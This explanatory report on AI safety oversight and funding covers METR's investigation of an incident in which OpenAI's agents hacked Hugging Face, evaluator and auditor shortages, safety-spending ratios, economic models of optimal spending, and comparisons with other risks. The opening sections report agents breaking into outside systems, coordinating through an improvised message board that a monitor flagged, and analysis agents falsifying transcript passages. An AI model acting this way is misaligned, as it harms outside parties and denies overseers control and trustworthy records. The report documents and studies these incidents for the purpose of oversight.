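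The investigators had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and let them run AI models on the data at high speed. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at roughly $400,000.

The investigators had much less time. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. The extra visits improved the report. On the third visit, the investigators learned that a term in the messages, which they had taken for a stage of one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had helped to direct hundreds of others.

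There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read in that time, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". About 7% of the transcripts they checked contained small passages that the agents had falsified, and a small fraction of the communication was missing from the data.

OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators report that OpenAI set the start at 26 June, but that almost every transcript they reviewed came from 7 July or later. The agreement left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent another attack.

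OpenAI published a separate report on the same day, which Wijk and his colleagues had not seen and had no mandate to check. It disclosed that on 27 June a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to agents using an improvised message board, and that on-call staff had decided the evaluation didn't need to stop (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing such an awkward fact. But METR did not investigate why the staff made that decision, though that may matter as much for preventing another attack as the agents' reasoning does. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that outside advisers it had engaged, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings.

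The company could also remove non-public information from the public version, and it limited that version to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, the removals took out nothing important to their conclusions.

METR needs good relations with developers, and Wijk and his colleagues acknowledge worrying that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. METR refused a fee but still wasn't fully independent, because it needed OpenAI's permission to do this kind of work again.

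A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested a law to require this after serious incidents. In OpenAI's defence, Platformer pointed out that no law had required the company to publish so much detail. Granting access voluntarily was better than refusing it, but a company can still refuse after the next incident.

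### Tests that are too short, and tests that escape

METR also has trouble measuring the newest models. One of its main measures is the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR has said that few of its tasks are long enough for the latest models. If a model completes nearly every task, METR can give a lower limit on the model's ability but can't tell how far above that limit the model is.

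Longer tasks would help, but they take time to build because METR needs to know how long people take to do them. If METR wanted 50 tasks of 40 hours each and had three experts attempt each one, the attempts would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work, before it could test any models. A philanthropist could easily pay for this, but by the time the experts finished, developers might have released models that needed still longer tasks.

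There is also no standard way to test how safely AI agents behave in the real world. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it. The tester would have to read every step to find the mistake, and METR's investigators already had far more steps than they could read.

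Some tests cause harm themselves. In cybersecurity evaluations run with the contractor Irregular, a misconfiguration let models reach real companies. To measure a model's hacking ability, evaluators have to give it something to attack. They therefore need security engineers to isolate the test as well as AI researchers to interpret the results, and a small group may struggle to hire both.

Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that someone had stolen an access key for an AI company's models from a machine that a METR researcher ran outside METR's own systems. METR noticed a large rise in usage, cut off the researcher's access and warned the company. METR found no further damage, and a security consultant agreed. It then tightened its rules on keeping credentials on outside machines. The harm was apparently small, but a breach of an evaluator with an employee's access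 to a frontier developer could expose much more. Developers therefore have a security reason to restrict outsiders' access, though they could also use it as an excuse to avoid scrutiny.

### More audits than auditors?

Demand for outside checks grew quickly in the second half of 2026. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. Later that month, the heads or senior executives of several technology companies signed the White House accord. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that the accord calls for internal monitoring teams, independent assessments, and independent board committees to see that each company fixes what the assessors find. State laws are also adding to demand.

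| Source of demand | What it asks of developers | Legally binding? | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Documents, access for evaluations, fines for breaches | Yes | The AI Office, with about 36 people in the main unit |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises, September 2026 | Evaluators inside the company | No | Outside organisations |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Independent assessments that go to a board committee | No | Assessors that the companies commission |
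| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Yes | The state, which can also draw on university researchers |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | Audits | Yes | Outside auditors |

The voluntary promises may create less work than they appear to. Developers can limit what an evaluator sees or stop using one, and the administration hasn't explained how it will check that companies follow the accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that studies technology, asked what role is left for government testers if companies hire their own evaluators.

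If companies do keep their promises, they need not take many evaluators. If each of the six companies whose leaders signed the accord took five full-time evaluators, the total would be 30, fewer than a third of AISI's technical staff but almost twice the 16 or so posts that CAISI's budget probably supports. McAleese counted about 600 technical safety staff worldwide in 2025, but many of them do research rather than evaluation. The companies would want experienced people, and the MATS interviews suggest they are the hardest to find.

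Serious incidents would also need investigators. METR wants developers to log such events systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst, or at least review the findings. It has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. The Hugging Face investigation took three people about four weeks from the first visit to publication, or at most 12 person-weeks. At that rate, two dozen investigations would take 288 person-weeks, or about six people working for a year. Most incidents are presumably simpler than that one, which involved 1,200 agents, so the true figure could be lower. A shortage of staff is therefore a poor reason not to investigate, although the same few experts would also be needed for every other kind of check.

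Nobody seems to have counted the qualified auditors, and without an agreed standard for AI audits it would be hard to say who qualifies. Whether there are enough probably depends on what the laws require. Checking that a company followed its own written safety procedures is similar to work that accounting and cybersecurity firms already do, and those firms could train more staff before 2028. Far fewer people can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers. If Illinois accepts audits that check procedures, there may well be enough auditors, but a developer with good paperwork could pass even if its model is dangerous.

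California's registry of auditors could help companies find one and, if it has strict entry conditions, keep out firms with no relevant skill, but it can't supply expertise that auditors lack. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further by requiring CAISI to license and supervise the organisations that audit frontier developers. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. If the bill had become law in 2026, CAISI would have had to take on the licensing without a permanent director.

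New York has shown that a government can find scientists quickly. In November, Governor Kathy Hochul launched a state testing programme at Binghamton University, with contributions from more than 80 researchers and computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership (Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*). Some of them may give it only a few hours a week, but they outnumber the main unit at the EU AI Office by more than two to one. However, the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly. The RAISE Act will increase those disclosures from January 2027, but it won't give the researchers access to unreleased models. By contrast, the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had privileged access but far too little time to use it.

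## Economic models and spending targets: how much would be enough

Whether safety spending is too low depends on the standard used. Proposed standards include a ratio to what the AI industry spends, a fixed share of research budgets, and a calculation of what survival is worth. By these standards, "enough" could mean $25 million for each new model or more than $2 trillion a year.

### Ratios of safety to AI spending

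The usual comparison is between safety grants and capital expenditure (capex), which here is mostly spending on data centres and chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported. In summer 2026, Manifund's digest listed about $554 million in philanthropic safety grants for 2025, or $1 for every $740 of capex. Manifund's later total of $566 million changes that to $1 for every $724.

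Adding the published estimates of company and government spending changes the ratio only moderately. McAleese's staff count implies about $45 million a year for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and AISI and CAISI had about $98 million between them. The total is then $709 million, a ratio of 1 to 578.

That total leaves out most of the computing power that companies use for safety research, which may be the largest item. Anthropic disclosed that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026 (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. Six per cent of that is $356 million, so over a full year one company's safety computing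 could cost more than all the private grants of 2025.

The 6% figure is a rough estimate. It covers one week, which may not be typical, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that Anthropic relied on best-effort labels to sort the work. The true share could be higher, because Anthropic counted computing as capability work when it served safety and capabilities equally.

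| Safety spending | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Private grants for 2025, earlier count ($554 million) | Four companies' capex, 2025 ($410 billion) | 1 to 740 |
| Private grants, company staff, AISI and CAISI, 2025 ($709 million) | Same | 1 to 578 |
| Private grants expected in 2026 ($1.85 billion) | Four companies' planned capex, 2026 ($725 billion) | 1 to 392 |
| Private grants for 2026 that outsiders could trace by autumn ($607 million) | Same | 1 to 1,194 |
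| Anthropic's safety computing, one week in July 2026 | All its research computing that week | About 1 to 17 |

The 2026 figures tell us little about the trend. Safety funding will have risen relative to capex if every forecast grant arrives, but fallen well below its earlier share if only the traceable grants do.

Much of this capital spending pays for serving customers rather than research. If, purely for illustration, a tenth of the $410 billion supported AI research, the first ratio would be 1:74 instead of 1:740. Research spending still far exceeds safety grants. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent at least $1.2 billion on training, research and internal use, more than twice what private donors gave to safety in the whole year.

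A much higher ratio of AI spending to safety spending, 10,000 to 1, circulates online. One web page that gives this ratio compares $100 billion of AI spending with $250 million to $400 million of safety spending, but those numbers produce a ratio of between 250 to 1 and 400 to 1. With $100 billion of AI spending, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 would mean that the whole world spent only $10 million on safety, which is about CAISI's budget.

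### The call for a third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) suggested spending at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper appeared in *Science* in May 2024.

The paper argues that developers can't solve the main safety problems just by training bigger models, and that the problems probably won't disappear as AI improves. Many of them have received little attention, so more research might make progress. The paper cites estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. It also describes spending a third of the budget on safety as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", although a company that did this could still spend twice as much on capabilities.

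The paper includes no calculation showing why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. The target is best read as a demand that safety become a main activity of AI research. It also covers a wide range of work, including bias, reliability and defences against misuse, so a company could get much closer to a third by relabelling engineering it already does.

No frontier developer seems to have adopted the target. OpenAI's earlier promise of 20% of its computing power came closest, but the company apparently never kept it. Gan points out that the White House accord of September 2026 does not require any particular amount of computing for safety. Anthropic, which devotes 6% of its research computing to safety, would have to increase that share more than fivefold to reach the target of a third. A third of its research computing in the first half of 2026 would have cost about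 $2 billion, more than Manifund expects from all private funders in the whole year.

A government could require AI companies to use a share of their computing for safety research instead of waiting for them to volunteer it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests setting one percentage for safety research, preferably done in the open, and another for serving customers. Outsiders would need to see how each company divides its computing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this breakdown, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. But someone would still have to decide which experiments count as safety research.

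### Jones's model of what survival is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of survival. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, imagines a typical American who divides income between consumption, *c*, and spending to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, *x*. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

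*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the benefit, or utility, of consuming *c* during the period. The chance of extinction is *δ*(*x*), which falls as spending rises. *V* is the utility of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and *β* reduces it slightly because it comes later. Spending more on safety lowers the first part of the sum and raises the second. The best amount is the one at which another dollar would do equal good in either use:

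*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the reduction in extinction risk that a dollar buys, −*δ*′(*x*), multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges the condition to find the share of income, *s*, that should go to reducing the risk:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

In this version, *δ* is the risk. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption.

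Jones estimates *v* from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies typically set at about $10 million when they evaluate safety rules. This value is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Dividing $10 million by the roughly $56,000 that each American consumes per year gives a *v* of about 180. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

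The baseline version of Jones's full model assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This figure can fall when spending is more effective. If a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk, optimal spending is 12.5%, because less money is needed to eliminate most of that risk.

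Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, letting the risk vary between 0% and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

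### Do the benefits cover the cost?

A simple calculation suggests that these recommendations may be too high. Spending 15.8% of income every year for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, or about $88,000 per person at $56,000 a year. (The model treats income and consumption before safety spending as the same.) This spending reduces the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, far less than the cost. The table repeats the calculation for other cases Jones reports.

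| Case | Jones's recommended share of GDP | Cost per person over ten years | Value of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | $88,000 | $33,000 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | $46,000 | $11,000 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | $130,000 | $80,000 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | $33,000 | $7,000 |
| Spending is more effective | 12.5% | $70,000 | $43,000 |

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model's period lasts ten years, and the person gives up consumption in all ten years. But the calculation measures the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes survival look ten times as valuable as it should relative to its cost. The shorter 1.8% calculation has the same problem and should give about 0.18% for a ten-year period.

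With the units corrected, there is still a case for large spending, but it depends heavily on the size of the risk. If Jones's other assumptions are unchanged, 15.8% of GDP is the right amount to spend for a risk of 10% instead of 1%, and 8.3% is right for a risk of 5%. Those risks match the medians in AI Impacts' 2024 and 2023 surveys, although the survey questions weren't limited to extinction within a decade.

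At Jones's baseline risk of 1%, optimal spending in the corrected model is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%. Jones also includes a case that gives weight to one future generation as large as the present population, which triples the value of survival. With that weight, optimal spending in the corrected model rises to about 2.7% of GDP at the same 1% risk.

A break-even calculation avoids most of these complications. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. At $10 million per life, the spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of the risk for someone who puts it at 1%, and about a sixtieth for someone who puts it at 5%.

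Current spending passes this test much more easily. The $1.85 billion that Manifund expects in 2026 is about $5 per American, so it needs to lower the risk by only about one in two million. This is a good reason to think some increase is worthwhile even if Jones's percentages are too high, though it doesn't show that the next billion would be equally useful.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, including nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on the interests of people in the distant future, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

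Some advocates have used Jones's percentages to measure the funding gap. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) cites a range of $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States. Three OOMs (orders of magnitude) is a factor of 1,000. The range is about 510 to 2,650 times the private grants of 2025, so the claim holds only towards the upper end of the range, even before correcting the units.

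Comparing Jones's figures with grants is also misleading because he uses "spending" in a wider sense. He compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back on economic activity, to limit a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In this wider sense, a country that delayed a profitable AI model would be spending money on safety even if it paid no researchers.

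### Dividing a company's computing power

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one company's choice about how to use its computing power. The company uses 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Over 18 months, it goes from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Gan assumes a 75% chance of losing control of AI along the way, based on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and also tests a risk of 25%.

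Moving computing power from customers to safety, so that safety gets 14.8% throughout, lowers the risk from 75% to about 58%. Customers lose the equivalent of roughly two months of service. For the same loss of service, the company can lower the risk to 51% by giving safety more computing power at the start. Early research protects against all later dangers, and the company has less customer demand to leave unmet while its models are still weak.

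Under this schedule, the company devotes more than a third of its computing power to safety at first, then reduces the share to 5% by the time it is halfway to its most capable model. This gives some support to the one-third target early on, but not permanently. The model also has sharply diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% makes safety knowledge grow only about a fifth faster, partly because Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power.

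The extra computing could come from capability research instead. This delays new models, which also hurts customers, but it gives safety researchers more time before each new danger. Taking computing from research makes more sense when research uses a large share of the total, because a small cut then causes little delay. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its computing expense in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. On that basis, Gan thinks the company should free up computing for extra safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be low enough to change that conclusion.

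### Objections to spending as a measure

All these models start from a guess about the probability of catastrophe. Jones argued in his interview with Gilson that even a 1% risk justifies large expenditure, so nobody needs to know the exact figure. The units problem weakens this argument. The corrected model recommends spending nothing at a 1% risk and 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk, and well-informed people's estimates of the risk differ by more than that gap. However, a government that spends nothing is also guessing, either that the risk is small or that money can't reduce it.

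We know even less about what extra money would achieve. Nobody has evidence of what happens when a country spends a year's GDP on AI safety, so Jones has to make an assumption about it. Dividing $310 billion among the 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff that McAleese counted would give each about $280 million, far more than the field could absorb, so the first increases would have to be much smaller.

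Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, which let funders spend money without deciding in advance which researchers will succeed. In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a solution if someone develops one, so the promise costs little if nobody does. They also admit that technical research may not solve the hardest problems in time. They think governments would then need extreme measures to stop companies cutting corners, and that no research budget, however large, could replace those measures.

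Some safety research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also makes AI more useful, so a larger safety budget could speed up the AI race. Gan tested fixed rules for dividing computing power under 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Where safety research had no effect on capabilities, not knowing how well it worked raised the risk of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points in the main comparison. Not knowing whether it also advanced capabilities raised the risk by up to 5.9 points.

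That result is less damning than it sounds, because in Gan's model safety work that also improves capabilities reduces the delay and the loss to customers, so a well-informed regulator would order more of it. But the model has only one company, and with several competitors the same discovery could help all of them move faster. Funders can reduce the danger by favouring work with little commercial use, such as tests for biological risks, although they will sometimes guess wrong about what developers can use.

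Laws may reduce risk more cheaply than research grants. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of making a developer test its models for dangerous abilities. The post puts METR's annual budget at $5 million and Apollo Research's at $15 million, and allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work. Its forecast for the cost of training GPT-6 was $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about a thousandth or less. Employees of AI companies told the blogger that complexity and staffing would be bigger burdens than the money. Testing can reveal a danger without showing how to remove it, so such a law would still depend on research.

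Delaying AI could cause a far larger loss than testing it, because people would have to wait for its benefits. Jones found in an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, that accepting quite large risks can be worthwhile if AI also prevents many deaths from disease. A forum post extends that paper's model by adding the option of pausing the release of advanced AI to work on safety, and by allowing for economic growth without advanced AI. Allowing for that growth weakens the case for accepting high risks, because rejecting advanced AI no longer means giving up all progress.

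In Gan's model, slower development can lower the risk because researchers learn more before the next dangerous model arrives. If they learn nothing, moving computing power out of capability research raises the risk, because people spend longer living with models that are already dangerous. A pause therefore works better when there is money for research, and it may also make that research more effective.

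Jones has suggested a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. A tax that raised $310 billion in 2026 would collect the equivalent of 43% of the four largest companies' planned capital expenditure. That would probably make many data centres unprofitable, and the resulting slowdown might reduce the risk more than the research the tax paid for.

Bengio and colleagues propose a rule that would avoid the need to choose a percentage. They would require frontier developers to make a "safety case", as companies in aviation and medical devices must. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that a product keeps risks within acceptable limits. A company could then spend very little on a fairly harmless model, but it would have to keep spending on a dangerous one until it could show that the risks were acceptable, or not release it.

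## Whether resources follow warnings: AI compared with other risks

Governments and companies seldom use economic models to decide how much to spend on a danger. The record of other risks only partly supports the common view that they ignore warnings until a disaster happens, spend heavily for a while and then lose interest. Some warnings brought in money before anyone came to harm, and some disasters brought in no lasting funding. If the common view is right, a shortage of money for AI safety would be an ordinary failing that has little to do with AI.

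### How attention rises and falls

The best-known account of fading interest is *Up and down with ecology* (1972), by the American economist Anthony Downs. It argues that public attention to domestic problems moves through an "issue-attention cycle". At first, hardly anyone worries about a problem. People then become alarmed about it and confident that they can solve it, until they realise what progress would cost. Interest then gradually declines. In the last stage, the problem gets less attention than at the peak, but usually more than before the cycle began.

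Downs relied on his own impressions rather than data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, which suggests that interest fades but the agencies it produced remain.

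The 66% figure is slightly overstated. It leaves out housing, where activity after the peak was about the same as before. In transport, one of the five areas, the number of changes per year fell, because the last "decade" in the data covers twelve and a half years. Organisational change is also a poor measure of funding. CAISI, for instance, has changed its name twice while its funding has stayed flat.

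In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied events that start such a cycle, including earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He called them "focusing events", sudden disasters that make citizens and officials pay attention to a problem and often demand solutions. Attention tended to rise with the damage and the news coverage, according to a summary of his work in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*.

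A focusing event can also draw attention away from other dangers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government concentrated on terrorism, and Birkland found that this focus had weakened the government's ability to manage natural disasters by the time Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Birkland (2009) later wrote that disasters create pressure to "do something", but that officials don't necessarily learn the right lesson from them.

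### Why politicians may wait for the disaster

Elections give politicians a reason to spend after a disaster rather than before it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared disaster damage, federal spending and votes for the president's party in about 3,100 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at how each county's vote changed with federal spending there, after allowing for national swings. Relief spending included compensation for lost crops and help for families, and preparedness spending included flood defences and hurricane planning.

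Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county. On average, $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

The neglected spending on preparedness seems to have been good value. A 1% increase over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the increase prevented about $49.4 million in damage, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. Flood defences keep working for years, so Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar after allowing for interest and wear.

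The margin of error on these estimates runs from about $1.60 to $13 saved per dollar within one cycle. The estimates are also averages, so if officials had already chosen the most urgent projects, the next one would save less.

In the study, voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals. Relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, won no votes, and neither did prevention. Many people cite the study as proof that voters reward rescue and ignore prevention, but it may instead show that voters prefer cheques to public goods. AI testing is a public good both before and after an accident, so on this reading even a disaster might not win votes for it.

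A later study suggests that voters can change their minds. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports that opposition comes mainly from misconceptions or a lack of information, not a lack of experience with disasters. Neither study explains the behaviour of foundations and companies, which face no elections and provide most of the known money for AI safety.

### Pandemics: panic and neglect

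After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the World Bank set up the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness to study how countries pay for pandemic preparedness. *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, the group's 2017 report, described a habit of "throwing money and resources at the problem" during an outbreak, then neglecting preparedness once news coverage faded. The group thought better preparedness might cost less than $1 per person a year in countries with reasonably good health systems.

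Aid figures from around the Ebola epidemic fit that description. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Micah, Bhangdia and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that spending on epidemic and pandemic preparedness rose from $180 million in 2013 to $1.01 billion in 2015, then fell to $480 million in 2017. The fall reversed almost two-thirds of the increase, although spending was still more than double its level before Ebola.

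Covid-19 then caused more than 18 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. In 2020 and 2021, donors gave poorer countries $37.8 billion to respond to it and $1.8 billion to prepare for future pandemics. That ratio, 21 to 1, is similar to the one Healy and Malhotra found for American disasters. Micah and colleagues calculate that the $1.8 billion was 12% of an expert panel's target. But the panel's target was an extra $15 billion each year, so the amount given over two years was only 6% of the $30 billion target for two years.

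Total health aid rose from about $50 billion a year before Covid-19 to a peak of about $80 billion, according to a speaker in CSIS's *The CommonHealth Live! on Financing Global Health in 2025*. By 2025 it had fallen to an estimated $39.1 billion, according to Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025). OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) projected another fall in 2026, which would take health aid from individual donor governments to its lowest level in almost two decades.

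Donors were cutting foreign aid in general, including money for pandemic preparedness, so they were not necessarily losing interest in pandemics in particular. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) describes the United States, long the leading funder, as having largely withdrawn from cooperation on global health. Health Policy Watch (2026) reported that Germany's draft budget for 2027 would cut its flexible funds for pandemic preparedness by 15.3%. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, the watchdog that WHO and the World Bank created in 2018, is closing this year. According to its *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the board warned in its last report that investment had not kept pace with the risk.

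At home, the US has similarly neglected its main grant for state and local health emergency preparedness. The grant fell from $918 million in fiscal 2003 to $735 million in fiscal 2023, a cut of about half after inflation, according to the advocacy group Trust for America's Health (2024). It was still $735 million in fiscal 2026 (Trust for America's Health, *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement*, 2026). Congress spent huge sums responding to Covid-19, but the pandemic led to no lasting increase in this grant.

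Some researchers doubt that this neglect is a mistake. *Closing the deal* (2026), by the REPPARE project at the University of Leeds, argues that the high returns claimed for preparedness depend on inflated estimates of how likely and how costly pandemics are. Micah and colleagues also mention research that found no association between countries' scores on traditional measures of preparedness and how they fared against Covid-19. That could mean that preparedness achieves little, or that the scores measured plans and laboratories when something else mattered more.

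### Biological weapons, asteroids, old software and reactors

The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975, bans these weapons but has no inspectors. In 1992 Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty with a large secret programme, and in 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. Member states created a support unit in 2006 with three staff. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put the convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. In 2022, after Covid-19 had shown how much harm a pathogen can do, the states agreed to add a fourth post. The shortage of money was only part of the problem, because the United States had rejected a draft inspection system in 2001 and without one even a much larger unit could not have carried out inspections.

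Asteroid detection did much better, though slowly. A comet's collision with Jupiter in 1994 reminded people that large impacts still happen. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre within ten years, and in 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020. Larger budgets came later, with yearly funding growing from $4 million in fiscal 2009 to $40 million in fiscal 2014, according to a 2014 report by NASA's inspector general. The meteor that injured more than a thousand people around the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 came too late to explain the start of this increase. Funding later reached about $150 million a year, partly to pay for an asteroid deflection test. NASA still missed the 2020 target by a wide margin.

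Spending on the year-2000 problem came before any harm. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers had pointed this out since the 1970s, but most organisations did little until the mid-1990s. The US Commerce Department estimated total American spending on repairs at about $100 billion, of which the federal government paid more than $8 billion. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, even in countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, so critics concluded that much of the money was wasted.

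American nuclear power companies funded a new safety organization after an accident that someone had warned about. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo warning that the same mistake could be far more serious under other conditions, but the manufacturer did not alert other plants in time. In March 1979 a similar sequence at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of the reactor's core. By December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute, funded by member companies' fees, inspects their plants and still employs hundreds of people.

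The companies had strong reasons to pay. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, and they expected stricter government rules if they did nothing. They also insured one another through a mutual company, so each had a financial interest in how the others ran their plants.

### What separates funded from unfunded warnings

| Case | Deadline | Clear task | Payer would bear much of the loss | Accident or attack first | Result |
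|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Heavy spending that stopped when the work was done |
| Nuclear plant safety | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Lasting institute within nine months |
| Asteroid detection | Set by Congress | Yes | Only in part | No major one | Large, lasting increase, years after the warnings |
| Pandemic preparedness | No | In part | Only in part | Yes, repeatedly | Surges followed by cuts |
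| Biological weapons treaty | No | No | Only in part | Yes, but small | A unit of three, later four |

An accident was neither necessary nor sufficient for a risk to attract lasting resources. Repairs for the year-2000 computer bug began without one, and Covid-19, the worst disaster in the table, protected preparedness budgets only briefly.

A clear task seems to matter more. Engineers could list the programs that needed repair, and astronomers can estimate what share of the large asteroids they have found. It also helps if whoever pays would bear the loss. A bank that left its software unrepaired risked its own business, while a government that funds a laboratory abroad gets only a small part of the benefit. But these influences can't be separated using five hand-picked cases. The nuclear companies had suffered an accident, faced heavy losses and feared regulation, and any one of these might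 have been enough.

AI safety has more in common with pandemic preparedness than with the year-2000 problem. Nobody knows when a catastrophe would happen, researchers disagree about what would make a very capable model safe, and a developer would bear only part of the damage. The developers have created nothing comparable to the nuclear institute, and the AI Safety Fund they helped set up had little more than $10 million.

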